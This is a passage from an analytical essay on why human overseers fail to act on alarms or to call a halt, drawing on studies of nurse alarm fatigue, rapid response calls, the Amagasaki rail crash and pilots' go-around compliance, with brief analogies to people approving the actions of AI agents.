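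Bonafide's group then ran a larger study on a children's medical unit, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. This time they could adjust for other influences, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Other factors did affect it. Nurses reached the room in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention and 10.7 if not. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, while those with several took 10.6. Each hour into the shift added 15% to response time, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. At that rate, response time would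 double in about five hours.

The second study is the better test for wards. It suggests that nurses were estimating how likely each alarm was to be serious, which is also how the researchers interpret it. It does not contradict the intensive care result, since it did not cover intensive care. It also cannot rule out alarm fatigue that builds up over months. When more than 99% of alarms need no action, every nurse has heard thousands of useless ones, and comparing a noisy two hours with a quiet two hours would not reveal such a gradual change. Nurses in their first year responded in half the time their colleagues took, 4.4 minutes against 8.8. That fits a gradual loss of responsiveness, but new nurses may also hurry because they can't yet judge which alarms can wait.

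In an earlier study of an adult orthopaedic ward, Paine and colleagues found that nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the top quarter for total alarms and 45.4 seconds for those in the bottom quarter. But the nurses were not slower for patients with more false alarms. This suggests that they were slower because the alarms kept them busy, and that distrust played little part. If so, extra staff would help as much as better sensors.

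### What nurses report about themselves

Far more studies survey nurses about alarm fatigue than measure how quickly they respond to alarms. Sterr (2026) notes that critical care nurses in countries including China, Italy, Poland and South Korea report medium to high scores on alarm fatigue questionnaires. These scores measure how nurses feel about alarms, which may have little to do with how quickly they answer them. The most conscientious nurses on a unit, for example, might well be the most tired of alarms because they run to every one.

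Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, surveyed 70 nurses in Munich. The 59 who completed the main questionnaire averaged 17.7 points out of 36, or 49%. Five of the questionnaire's nine statements concern the nurse's own reactions, such as lost concentration or headaches. The other four concern the ward, for instance whether staff adjust alarm limits to each patient. These four contributed more than two fifths of the average score, and the highest-scoring statement was about whether the ward regularly updates its alarm instructions. A nurse on a badly organised ward could therefore score highly without becoming less responsive to alarms.

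The Munich study found no significant difference between experienced nurses and newcomers, but only six of the nurses who completed its questionnaire had a year's experience or less. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gap Bonafide's group saw on video.

An opinion can also be reported as fact when one review cites another. Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven studies in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*. In one of those studies, 93% of nurses agreed that alarm fatigue may cause staff to silence or ignore alarms. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cite the review as showing that 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The nurses had agreed only that this can happen. Their concern is still reasonable, because silencing an alarm can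 remove it for everyone, as with the general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

*The association between alarm burden and nurse burnout in U.S. hospitals* analysed answers from 2,131 nurses. Those who at least occasionally felt overwhelmed by alarms had about two and a half times the odds of high burnout, even after adjusting for staffing and working conditions. Even with a sample this large, the study cannot show whether alarms wore these nurses out or whether nurses who were already burned out found the same alarms harder to bear.

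### Matching the alarm's reliability

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) sounded alarms while students worked on a task that demanded close attention. The experimenters set the share of true alarms at 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the condition. About nine students in ten responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them. Psychologists call this probability matching. Roughly one student in ten responded to all the alarms or to none.

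Matching is never the cheapest policy unless people can tell which alarms are true. Suppose that 1,000 indistinguishable alarms sound, 100 of them true, and that, as in the previous section, a needless stop costs $10,000 and a miss costs $990,000. An overseer who stops the system at every alarm costs the organisation $9 million. One who matches stops it at a random 100 alarms, of which about 10 are true. The 90 misses and 90 needless stops then cost $90 million, ten times as much. The overseer should act on every alarm because each has a 10% chance of being true, well above the 1% stopping threshold. If the chance were below the threshold, the overseer should act on none.

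Fernandes and colleagues cite a claim that nurses match too, so that nurses who believe 10% of alarms are true will respond to about 10%. But in counts that Paine and colleagues collected, nurses responded far more often than matching would predict. In one adult intensive care unit, 25% of alarms were actionable, but nurses responded to 93%. On an adult ward, 22% were actionable, and nurses responded to 47%. Each count covered only about 200 alarms at one hospital. Nurses perhaps respond more often because ignoring a real alarm could kill someone, whereas a student in an experiment loses very little.

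### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguished compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, getting on with other things while it is quiet. False warnings ought to reduce compliance, so a nurse who has answered fifty false alarms may not come for the next one. Missed faults ought to reduce reliance, so a nurse whose monitor stayed quiet during a crisis may check on the patient even when no alarm sounds.

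Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are separate behaviours. They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults, with an automated aid that could either raise false warnings or miss faults. Missed faults seemed to affect only reliance. False warnings affected both, and they harmed overall performance more than missed faults did.

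One plausible reason is that false warnings are easier to notice than missed faults. Anyone who checks a false warning learns it was wrong, but when the alarm misses a fault, the person may miss it too. People may then judge the whole system by the errors they see. This would also explain an exception mentioned in the first section, an experiment in which misses were as easy to spot as false alarms and both affected trust similarly.

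Raising an alarm's limit reduces false warnings and should lead people to comply with it again, but the alarm will also miss more faults. If those misses are hard to see, people will keep relying on its silence when it is less safe to do so. Lowering the limit causes more false warnings. People may then stop trusting the alarm, whether it sounds or stays silent, and spend their time on the checks it was meant to save them.

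### When people keep responding

Air traffic controllers receive an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 of these alerts at American control centres and found that 45% were false, with centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were true, and these controllers responded no more slowly. Often, controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

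The evidence on tornado warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one standard deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found that the actual share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Residents' estimates of that share were also unrelated to the actual figure, and those who gave higher estimates were, if anything, more likely to take protective action.

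The tornado casualty figures come from real disasters but do not show how people responded to the warnings, so some other difference between places might explain them. The surveys record what people say they do, which may be more prudent than what they actually do. But if residents really don't know how often local warnings are false, it is harder to see how they could have learned to ignore the warnings.

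Many of these results could differ because some people had evidence besides the alarm. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, so they can dismiss a false alert without becoming less responsive to true ones. Students in an alarm experiment usually have little evidence except how accurate the alarm has been. The ward nurses whose phones showed only "monitor" were in a position more like the students', at least until they reached the room. When nurses knew that an alarm signalled a lethal rhythm, they arrived in about a minute, despite the many useless alarms they had heard. Approval prompts for AI agents can show the command itself, but this helps only if the user still reads it.

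Frequency probably matters as well. A household may hear a few tornado warnings a year, while an intensive care bed can produce 187 audible alarms in a day. The share of false alarms also differs greatly. The controllers' alerts were right more than half the time, but fewer than one in 200 alarms in Bonafide's second study needed action. An alarm that is wrong half the time may therefore do little harm if an overseer can quickly check it. We can't assume the same of an alarm that is wrong 99% of the time, and still less of one the overseer can't check.

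### Cutting the number of alarms

If useless alarms slow people down, removing them should speed people up. Hospitals have certainly managed to remove them. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight studies of ways to reduce alarms, including these:

| Setting | Main change | Alarms | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery room, randomised trial | Oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer | More cases of low oxygen lasting over a minute (6% against 2%) |
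| Cardiac unit | Wider limits and new alarm priorities | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Children's ward | Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes, earlier end to monitoring | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deteriorations |
| Cardiac and step-down units | Daily electrode changes | 46% fewer per bed | No safety result |
| Adult ward | Oxygen monitoring for every patient, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day afterwards; no earlier count | Rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |

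The randomised trial in the recovery room gives the cleanest comparison. With the lower limit, staff received far fewer alarms, but more patients spent over a minute short of oxygen. The result on the adult ward looks safest, but that programme also began monitoring every patient, which may have prevented the emergencies regardless of the number of alarms. Changing electrodes is more attractive in principle, since a better signal can remove false warnings without delaying real ones.

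The 89% cut came at Boston Medical Center, where weekly alarms fell from 87,829 to 9,967, according to EBSCO's *Alarm Fatigue*. Many nurses said they had more time for patients, which is a benefit even if they responded to the remaining alarms as before. But the main results of all eight studies concern alarm counts or patients' safety, not whether nurses became quicker to respond. Stallard, summarising a later review of alarm research, similarly reports that few studies link a change in the number of alarms to outcomes for nurses or patients.

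Two studies looked at how people responded to alarms, and at first sight both support cutting the number of alarms. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated hospital unit. Half of them faced 18 alarms at the default settings, and half faced 11 at settings adjusted to the patient. The first group dealt with 68.9% of their alarms and the second with 86.7%. The second group also made fewer errors and reported a lower workload.

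However, all seven alarms that the researchers removed were non-actionable, which by itself could raise the percentage. Both groups faced the same eight actionable alarms. If everyone answered all eight, the averages would imply that the first group also answered about 44% of its ten non-actionable alarms, and the second group about 51% of its three. The overall percentages are therefore compatible with no improvement on the actionable alarms. The lower workload is better evidence of a benefit.

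Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) trained nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit to manage alarms, and observed the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after it (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*). The training covered skin preparation, electrode changes and alarm limits. False alarms fell by 53.8%, from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

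The raw counts are less encouraging. Effective responses fell from 270 to 245, and their percentage rose only because the total number of alarms fell faster. True alarms, counting technical faults, almost doubled from 142 to 267. Better alarm limits might account for some of that increase, but so might sicker patients in the second period, and there is no way to tell without a comparison unit. The number of alarms that went completely unanswered did fall, from 298 to 175, mostly among alarms about breathing rate and blood oxygen, the two types whose false alarms fell most in number. The study also provides another rough check on probability matching, since the share of true alarms rose from about 20% to 51% while the share of effective responses rose by only eight percentage points.

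Changing alarm settings may do little to improve nurses' views of their alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* surveyed 24 intensive care nurses before and after a hospital changed its default alarm limits and gave staff a training session. In both surveys, most complained that it was hard to tell which device was sounding and that the unit lacked clear policies on alarms.

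Hospitals can also help nurses to sort alarms without removing any. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a simulation in which nurses worked with and without a wearable device that helped them to work out which alarms needed attention first. Each nurse received 30 alarms both times, and only three were important. With the device, nurses reached the important alarms much sooner, with a median improvement of 118%. The patients were simulated, but the result fits what Bonafide's group saw on a real ward, where nurses came quickly if they could tell that an alarm was serious.

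## Does fear of blame keep people from calling a halt?

Many hospitals let a nurse call an emergency team to a patient's bedside without asking a doctor first. If the patient turns out to be fine, everyone on the team knows who called. Some nurses say this makes them hesitate, but it is much harder to show how many calls it prevents.

### Calling the rapid response team

A rapid response team, usually made up of critical care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, goes to patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse. Calling the team escalates care and doesn't switch anything off, but a nurse deciding whether to call faces the same uncertainty as someone overseeing an AI system.

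Hospitals publish criteria for these calls. In *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025) interviewed six nurses at an Ontario teaching hospital. The hospital's posted criteria included reduced consciousness, a newly fast or slow heartbeat, difficulty getting enough oxygen, and high or low blood pressure with symptoms. Nurses could also call because they were worried, even if every reading looked normal.

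Written criteria set the threshold for calling the team, so a nurse who follows them should not have to justify a call. The six nurses still rarely called without consulting a colleague they trusted, and they first tried to improve the patient's condition themselves. Some held back if they had heard that the team was busy elsewhere. One nurse found it intimidating that a call could go out over the loudspeakers to the whole hospital. A junior nurse feared that the team would arrive to find a problem that a better nurse could have managed alone.

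Fear of blame doesn't explain all of this. A nurse who doesn't want to pull the team away from a sicker patient is weighing the real harm a needless call could do. Three of the six interviewees also knew that the interviewer worked on the hospital's response team, which may have made them more polite about it.

Other interview studies have found the same fear. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a synthesis of such studies, cites an earlier review that linked fear of criticism for "incorrect" calls to inexperience, inadequate criteria and dismissive responses from the team. Better criteria and less dismissive responses might therefore help.

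### How often the call comes late or never

Researchers count a failure when a patient meets the criteria for calling a rapid response team and staff call it late or not at all. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* divides these failures into three stages: staff may not detect an abnormal reading, record it, or act on it. Fear of criticism mainly affects whether they act.

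*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) found such a failure in 22.1% of 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital. An Australian study, summarised in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems in Managing Deteriorating Patients*, looked at the 24 hours before the emergency team came to 200 ward patients. In that time, 157 patients had met a lower set of criteria, which should have prompted an urgent clinical review. The researchers found no documentation of the first time the patient met these criteria for 136 of the 157, and no record of any nursing action for 91.

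Both studies included only patients who eventually got a call. They probably understate the problem, because they leave out patients who met the criteria and never got one. Neither figure measures fear, however. A blank record is at least as consistent with a nurse never noticing the reading as with a nurse noticing it and being afraid to call.

Few people may report fear of blame when a survey asks about it directly. In a survey published in 2006, Jones and colleagues asked 351 ward nurses at a Melbourne teaching hospital about calling its emergency team. Only 2% said they limited their calls for fear of criticism of their care, and 10% for fear of being told that the patient was not ill enough. But 72% said they would call the ward doctor before the team, which went against the hospital's protocol.

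On those figures, deference to doctors looks like a much bigger obstacle than fear of blame, but the two are hard to separate. Nurses in the Ontario study said it was difficult to call the team after a doctor had told them to do nothing, because calling implied that they trusted their own judgement over the doctor's. The earlier review also linked the habit of calling the doctor first to fear of criticism. Some of the 72% may have been avoiding blame without describing it that way, while others may have thought that the doctor knew the patient better.

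### Can hospitals get staff to call more often?

In the largest test, the MERIT trial, Hillman and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce emergency teams, with calling criteria and staff training, or to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new system had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others.

Willingness to call can therefore change a great deal. But the trial changed the team, the criteria and the training together, so we can't tell whether staff became less afraid or just learned whom to call and when. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a study in which education and oversight raised the number of calls. The reason for that increase is also unclear, since oversight might make staff afraid of not calling.

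The extra calls in MERIT did not clearly help patients. The combined rate of unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the new system and 5.86 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

*Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, suggests some reasons. Fewer than half of the patients who needed urgent intensive care had met the calling criteria, so staff who followed the criteria perfectly would still have missed many of them. Staff also referred about 90% of the patients who did meet the criteria to intensive care teams, whether or not the hospital had the new system, so patients could get help without a rapid response call.

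This weakens the case for treating every missing call as dangerous. Delays may still do harm, because a referral can come too late. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite some studies that associate the teams with fewer deaths and cardiac arrests, and others that found no reduction in deaths.

How the team behaves when it arrives may matter as much as the official rules. One Ontario nurse said the next call was easier after team members told them it was okay to have called. This is the hot stove effect in reverse, since a kind reception keeps the nurse calling long enough to learn which calls are useful. Another nurse wanted refresher training on which calls were appropriate, but saw that a list of inappropriate ones might discourage people from calling. Any attempt to reduce needless calls carries that risk, even if nobody is punished.

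### The Amagasaki derailment

The penalties at West Japan Railway (JR West) were much heavier than awkwardness at a bedside. On April 25, 2005, one of its commuter trains derailed on a curve near Amagasaki, outside Osaka, and hit an apartment building, killing the driver and 106 passengers and injuring 562 people. The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's official report, *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2007), put the train's speed at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70 km/h.

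The driver was 23 and had been driving for less than a year. In June 2004, three weeks into the job, he had let his attention wander and overrun a station by 100 metres, which delayed the train by eight minutes. JR West took him off driving for 13 days of "day-shift retraining". He lost about 47,000 yen in pay and allowances, and the company cut another 50,000 yen from his bonus.

The retraining consisted largely of writing essays. According to the Commission, many of the assigned topics were about attitude and none were about braking. A colleague who was retraining at the same time said that the driver had to write in full view of other drivers reporting for duty. Supervisors kept sending back essays that lacked the phrases they wanted. The driver told a friend that he might lose his job as a driver if he made another mistake.

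Some drivers defended the system. The same colleague thought it had been useful, because people took more care to avoid being put on show again. Another said writing about his reaction to an accident had taught him not to panic. The retraining may have prevented some mistakes, but the Commission's evidence also shows that drivers tried to hide them. One admitted asking a conductor to understate an overrun. JR West punished drivers more severely if they hid a mistake. Half of the 321 retraining periods in its Osaka branch over two years lasted three days or less, but drivers who had concealed or misreported something got 19, 22 and 35 days.

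On the morning of the crash, the driver overran Itami station by about 72 metres, according to The Japan Times' *JR, train driver faulted in final report on crash* (2007). He then phoned the conductor and asked for a false report. The conductor radioed the control centre that the train had gone 8 metres too far and was a minute and a half late. While the conductor and the control centre were talking, the driver reached the curve and braked too late.

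The Commission graded its conclusions on a four-step scale, from certain to merely possible:

| Conclusion | Degree of certainty |
|---|---|
| Late braking sent the train into the curve too fast and derailed it | Almost certain |
| The driver was distracted because he was listening to the radio call and thinking up excuses, partly for fear of retraining | Highly likely |
| JR West's way of managing drivers contributed to his request for a false report and to his distraction | Possible |

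The Commission was thus fairly confident that the driver was worried about retraining, but much less willing to say that the company's policy had contributed to the crash. Translation can easily obscure this difference in confidence. *Legislation Governing Railway Safety in Japan*, a transport ministry presentation (Adachi, 2025), introduces the first conclusion with "It is speculated", which makes the firmest of the three conclusions sound like a guess.

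The investigation later came under suspicion because a member of the Commission had leaked information to JR West's president and argued for changes to the draft that the president wanted, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *JR 西日本福知山線事故調査に関わる不祥事問題の検証と事故調査システムの改革に関する提言（案）* (2011). The review team that examined the scandal took a firmer view of the crash, calling Amagasaki a typical organisational accident in which problems at JR West had induced the driver's error, according to the Board.

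In a survey of JR West drivers, about one in five admitted having exceeded the limit on the same curve at least once, mostly by no more than 5 km/h, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *運転士アンケート集計結果* (2011). Common reasons were keeping to the timetable, making up lost time, braking late and not paying attention. Drivers had to sign their answers, and five years had passed since the crash, so the true share may well have been different. Nobody reported a speed anywhere near 116 km/h, but the answers show that drivers could go too fast without any fear of retraining.

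The Amagasaki driver's case suggests that fear of punishment can lead people to hide mistakes, and perhaps distract them. It is weaker evidence that this fear stops people from stepping in, because the driver was not deciding whether to call a halt, unlike the JR West staff who kept the bullet train Nozomi 34 running in 2017 despite signs of a fault.

An earlier incident in his career comes closer. In 2002, when he was a conductor, his train ran through a station where it should have made an extra stop. He could have pulled the emergency brake, but the written instructions were unclear and he let the train go on. JR West gave him four days of retraining and a reprimand for failing to stop the train. Blame of this kind should, if anything, encourage people to brake when in doubt.

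The Commission advised encouraging reporting without punishment. Similar speeding had happened before the crash, and the drivers had not told the company. One driver had broken the limit on the same curve while working out how to excuse something he had told the control centre. But in a JR West safety committee's discussion of near-miss reports, one member had said it was too early to let them go unpunished.

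### How people judge a stop afterwards

An overseer's fear of blame is reasonable if other people really do judge stops harshly. Two well-known biases affect such judgements.

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even if the person who made it could not have known the outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates judged medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with heart disease, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the decision higher if the man survived than if he died, although they knew everything the surgeon had known.

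The first of these studies had only 20 participants, too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. Each student also saw both outcomes, and some remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the study with 692 people and showed each only one outcome. The bias appeared again, even though participants said that outcomes should not affect their judgement. Doctors and medical students also show the bias, although in one sample of 181 the more senior ones showed it less.

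Outcome bias can lead managers to blame overseers either for stopping a system or for leaving it running. When faults are rare but missing one can do serious harm, good overseers make many needless stops. A manager who judges each decision by its result may therefore prefer someone who never stops the system, as long as the missed faults do little harm or go unnoticed. If a missed fault kills somebody, the same manager will probably ask why the overseer did nothing.

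Given outcome bias, we would therefore expect people to blame overseers often but mildly for needless stops, and rarely but severely for misses. Which matters more to an overseer depends on how bad the misses are and how often anyone traces them to the person responsible.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. In a scenario that Spranca, Minsk and Baron published in 1991, a tennis player knows that an opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. The intention and the result are the same in both cases, but many people think recommending it is worse.

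Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 21 samples from such experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis. The average difference was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It was larger for judgements of blame and morality than for people's own decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

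Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. Pressing a stop button is an action and letting the system run usually isn't, so the bias predicts more blame for a needless stop than for a miss (failing to stop the system when it should be stopped) that does equal harm. But a miss often does far more harm, which could outweigh the bias. People may also be less forgiving of inaction by an overseer, whose job is to step in, than by a bystander.

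The design of the system also affects what counts as doing nothing. When Claude Code waits for permission before running a command, doing nothing keeps the command from running, so omission bias would favour holding back. If the program went ahead by default and the user had to interrupt it, omission bias would favour letting it run. These predictions come from experiments about surgeons, gambles and salad dressing, so they may not hold for people who oversee AI.

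### Stated reasons, behaviour and causes

The best-supported claim is that some people give fear of criticism as a reason for holding back. Nurses gave this reason in several interview studies, and some of them thought well of the team they hesitated to call. Interviews are a poor way to find out how common the fear is, and the low figures from Melbourne are a reason not to assume that it is the main obstacle. Self-reports can understate the fear, because nurses may be ashamed to admit it, or overstate it, because they may find it a more acceptable excuse than not having noticed the patient's condition.

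The evidence from behaviour is weaker. Hospital staff often call for help late, but records rarely show why. There is detailed evidence about one frightened driver in the Amagasaki rail crash, and his colleagues admitted similar evasions. But the case has no comparison group and is more about hiding an error than declining to stop.

The evidence is weakest on whether fear of blame causes people to hold back. MERIT randomised hospitals, but to a whole package of changes, while the experiments on bias randomised what observers read and did not measure whether the people being judged became more cautious. In a stronger test, researchers would promise staff on randomly chosen wards that nobody would criticise a call made in good faith, and would keep the team, criteria and training the same on every ward. They would need to count the patients who met the criteria as well as the calls, because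 a rise in calls could mean either fewer missed patients or more needless calls.

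## Why do people with clear authority to stop still carry on?

Hospitals give nurses criteria for when they may call the emergency team. Airlines go further and order their pilots to abandon a landing that isn't going to plan. The Japanese railway JR West tells its staff to take the safest action when they don't know what is wrong with a train. Yet pilots break the airline rule nearly every time it applies, and in December 2017 railway staff kept a bullet train with a cracked frame running for more than three hours.

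### How often pilots go around

A plane coming in to land should settle into a steady descent, on course, at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps down. Airlines typically require this by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, or by 500 feet in clear weather. If the plane does not meet these conditions below that height, the approach is "unstable" and the crew must go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again.

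About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). The other 97% or so end in a landing that breaks the rules.

The 3% figure is old and rests largely on a 2011 review. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) adds off-the-record accounts from organisations that had tracked compliance. Most put their compliance rate at 3% to 5%, but a couple of airlines said theirs was close to 100%.

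Flight data provide a rough check. In a sample of almost 500,000 flights that Blajev and Curtis describe, crews went around on 0.29% of approaches, for any reason. If 4% of those approaches were unstable, compliance was at most about 7%, even if every go-around followed an unstable approach.

It is unclear whether pilots comply more often now. Blajev and Curtis urged the industry to track compliance worldwide and publish the results every year. The industry does publish accident rates. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how often pilots follow the rule.

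Pilots who ignore the rule against landing from an unstable approach seldom come to harm. On the older compliance figures, a million flights include about 38,800 such landings. Even if those landings had caused every accident in 2025, only about one in 29,000 would have ended in an accident. At that rate, a pilot who made ten of them a year could expect to go nearly 3,000 years without an accident, so experience does little to correct the habit.

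Blajev and Curtis nevertheless call non-compliance arguably the greatest threat to flight safety, and estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. That may be too high. They seem to have multiplied the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83%, the share that a go-around could have prevented. In their summary, however, the 83% comes from a study of runway excursions, in which a plane runs off the runway, and excursions make up only a third of accidents. If the 83% applies only to excursions, going around could prevent about 27% of all accidents, which is still a large share.

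### What pilots remembered

The Foundation hired a behavioural research company, The Presage Group, to find out why pilots land anyway. In an online survey, 2,340 pilots from around the world each described a recent unstable approach, including what they noticed, felt and discussed in the minutes before they decided.

Over the previous five years, some of the pilots had only gone around from unstable approaches, some had only landed, and about half had done both. The researchers randomly assigned the pilots who had done both to recall either their last go-around or their last unstable landing. Without random assignment, the survey might only have shown that cautious pilots differ from bold ones.

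Random assignment made the two groups of pilots comparable, but the flights they recalled still differed. The pilots who recalled a go-around were more likely to report wind shear (20% versus 13%), insufficient visibility (19% versus 10%) and a wet or otherwise contaminated runway (12% versus 6%). Some may have gone around simply because conditions were worse. Pilots may also have remembered a flight as more or less dangerous than it was, to fit what they did.

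The table compares the randomly assigned groups. Pilots answered the questions about agreement on a scale from 1 to 6 and rated influences on their decision from 1 to 4.

| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
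| Agreed with the company's policy (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24 | No |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% | No |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% | No |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 | No |
| Influence of commercial pressure, such as schedules (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Influence of pressure from peers (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 | Yes |

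Pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed most, by far, in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Those who landed mostly thought they could handle it. In *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013), the top four reasons pilots gave for landing all concerned the crew's ability to compensate, such as their experience.

Hardly any pilots expected a reprimand for going around, and roughly half said their company reprimanded pilots for unstable approaches. If formal penalties determined what pilots did, they would go around far more often. Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots who landed felt less support for safety from their companies, but the difference was small and disappeared when they compared only the randomly assigned groups.

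Companies seem to have reacted very little to unstable landings. Pilots who had made one gave low scores, about 2.2 out of 6, both to the statement that their company had criticised them and to the statement that it had supported them. Smith and colleagues argue that this lack of response lets rule-breaking become normal.

Pilots who landed tended to think afterwards that they should have decided differently. They averaged 4.15 out of 6 on that question, compared with 1.43 for those who went around. The pilots who landed also agreed more strongly that they had taken a needless risk than the others agreed that they had gone around needlessly. Most of these landings turned out normally, so bad outcomes alone don't explain the regret. The survey may have encouraged some of it, though, by asking pilots to go through their decision step by step.

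### What managers knew

Managers could have noticed how often crews broke the rule, since 91% of those surveyed worked at an airline that analysed its flight data. Only 164 of the 880 visits to the managers' survey led to a completed response (19%), compared with 34% for the pilots' much longer survey. The analysis covers 128 managers who either had some say over go-around policy or checked the quality of daily operations.

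Only 27% of them estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their average estimate was 20%. The average estimate for their own airlines was 34%. More than a third disagreed that they debriefed every crew that had broken the go-around policy.

Blajev and Curtis take the high estimates as a sign that managers were badly informed, and many probably were. But the researchers had no flight data from these airlines to check the answers against, and some managers may have been counting a different set of approaches. Many monitoring programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, while most policies require a go-around for breaking just one. If crews go around more often when an approach breaks several limits, a manager relying on such a programme's reports could accurately give a compliance rate well above 3%.

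The low response rate is also a reason for caution. Blajev and Curtis suspect that the managers who answered were more concerned about the problem than those who did not. If so, managers across the industry knew even less than the respondents did.

### Rules that pilots found unrealistic

The monitoring programmes also suggest that airlines don't take every breach seriously. The manual requires a pilot whose speed is slightly too high to go around, but the company may have set its monitoring software to ignore that case.

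Pilots' own limits are looser than the official ones. In a second experiment, 1,754 pilots read about a hypothetical landing in clear weather and said how far off course or off speed they would have to be before they would go around. The researchers randomly varied the wind, runway length and braking conditions. According to Smith and colleagues, more than 80% of pilots saw no need to go around at 1,000 feet if the plane was 10 knots above its reference speed. More than half still saw no need at 500 feet, as did nearly one in five at 50 feet.

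Pilots were stricter about the flight path. Between 30% and 40% would accept being outside the official limit at 1,000 feet, but only 10% would at 500 feet. Poor braking conditions made them much less tolerant generally. These answers look like considered judgements about which errors a crew can correct in the time left, though they could also be habits that years of uneventful landings have reinforced.

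The official rules are not entirely consistent either. Blajev and Curtis point out that under the Foundation's older guidelines, a plane circling to land can line up with the runway as late as 300 feet, but a plane flying straight in must be stable by 500 feet. A pilot could reasonably wonder why the straight approach needs the stricter limit.

In *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues name complex or restrictive criteria as one of the largest reasons for non-compliance. Some airlines list up to eight things to check, and the permitted speed range can be as narrow as 10 knots, which is hard to hold in gusty wind. But disagreement with the rules can't be the whole explanation. In the Presage survey, pilots who recalled landing agreed with their company's policy about as much as those who recalled going around. A general dislike of the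 rules might explain why compliance is low everywhere, but not why the same pilot goes around on one day and lands on another.

### The dangers of going around

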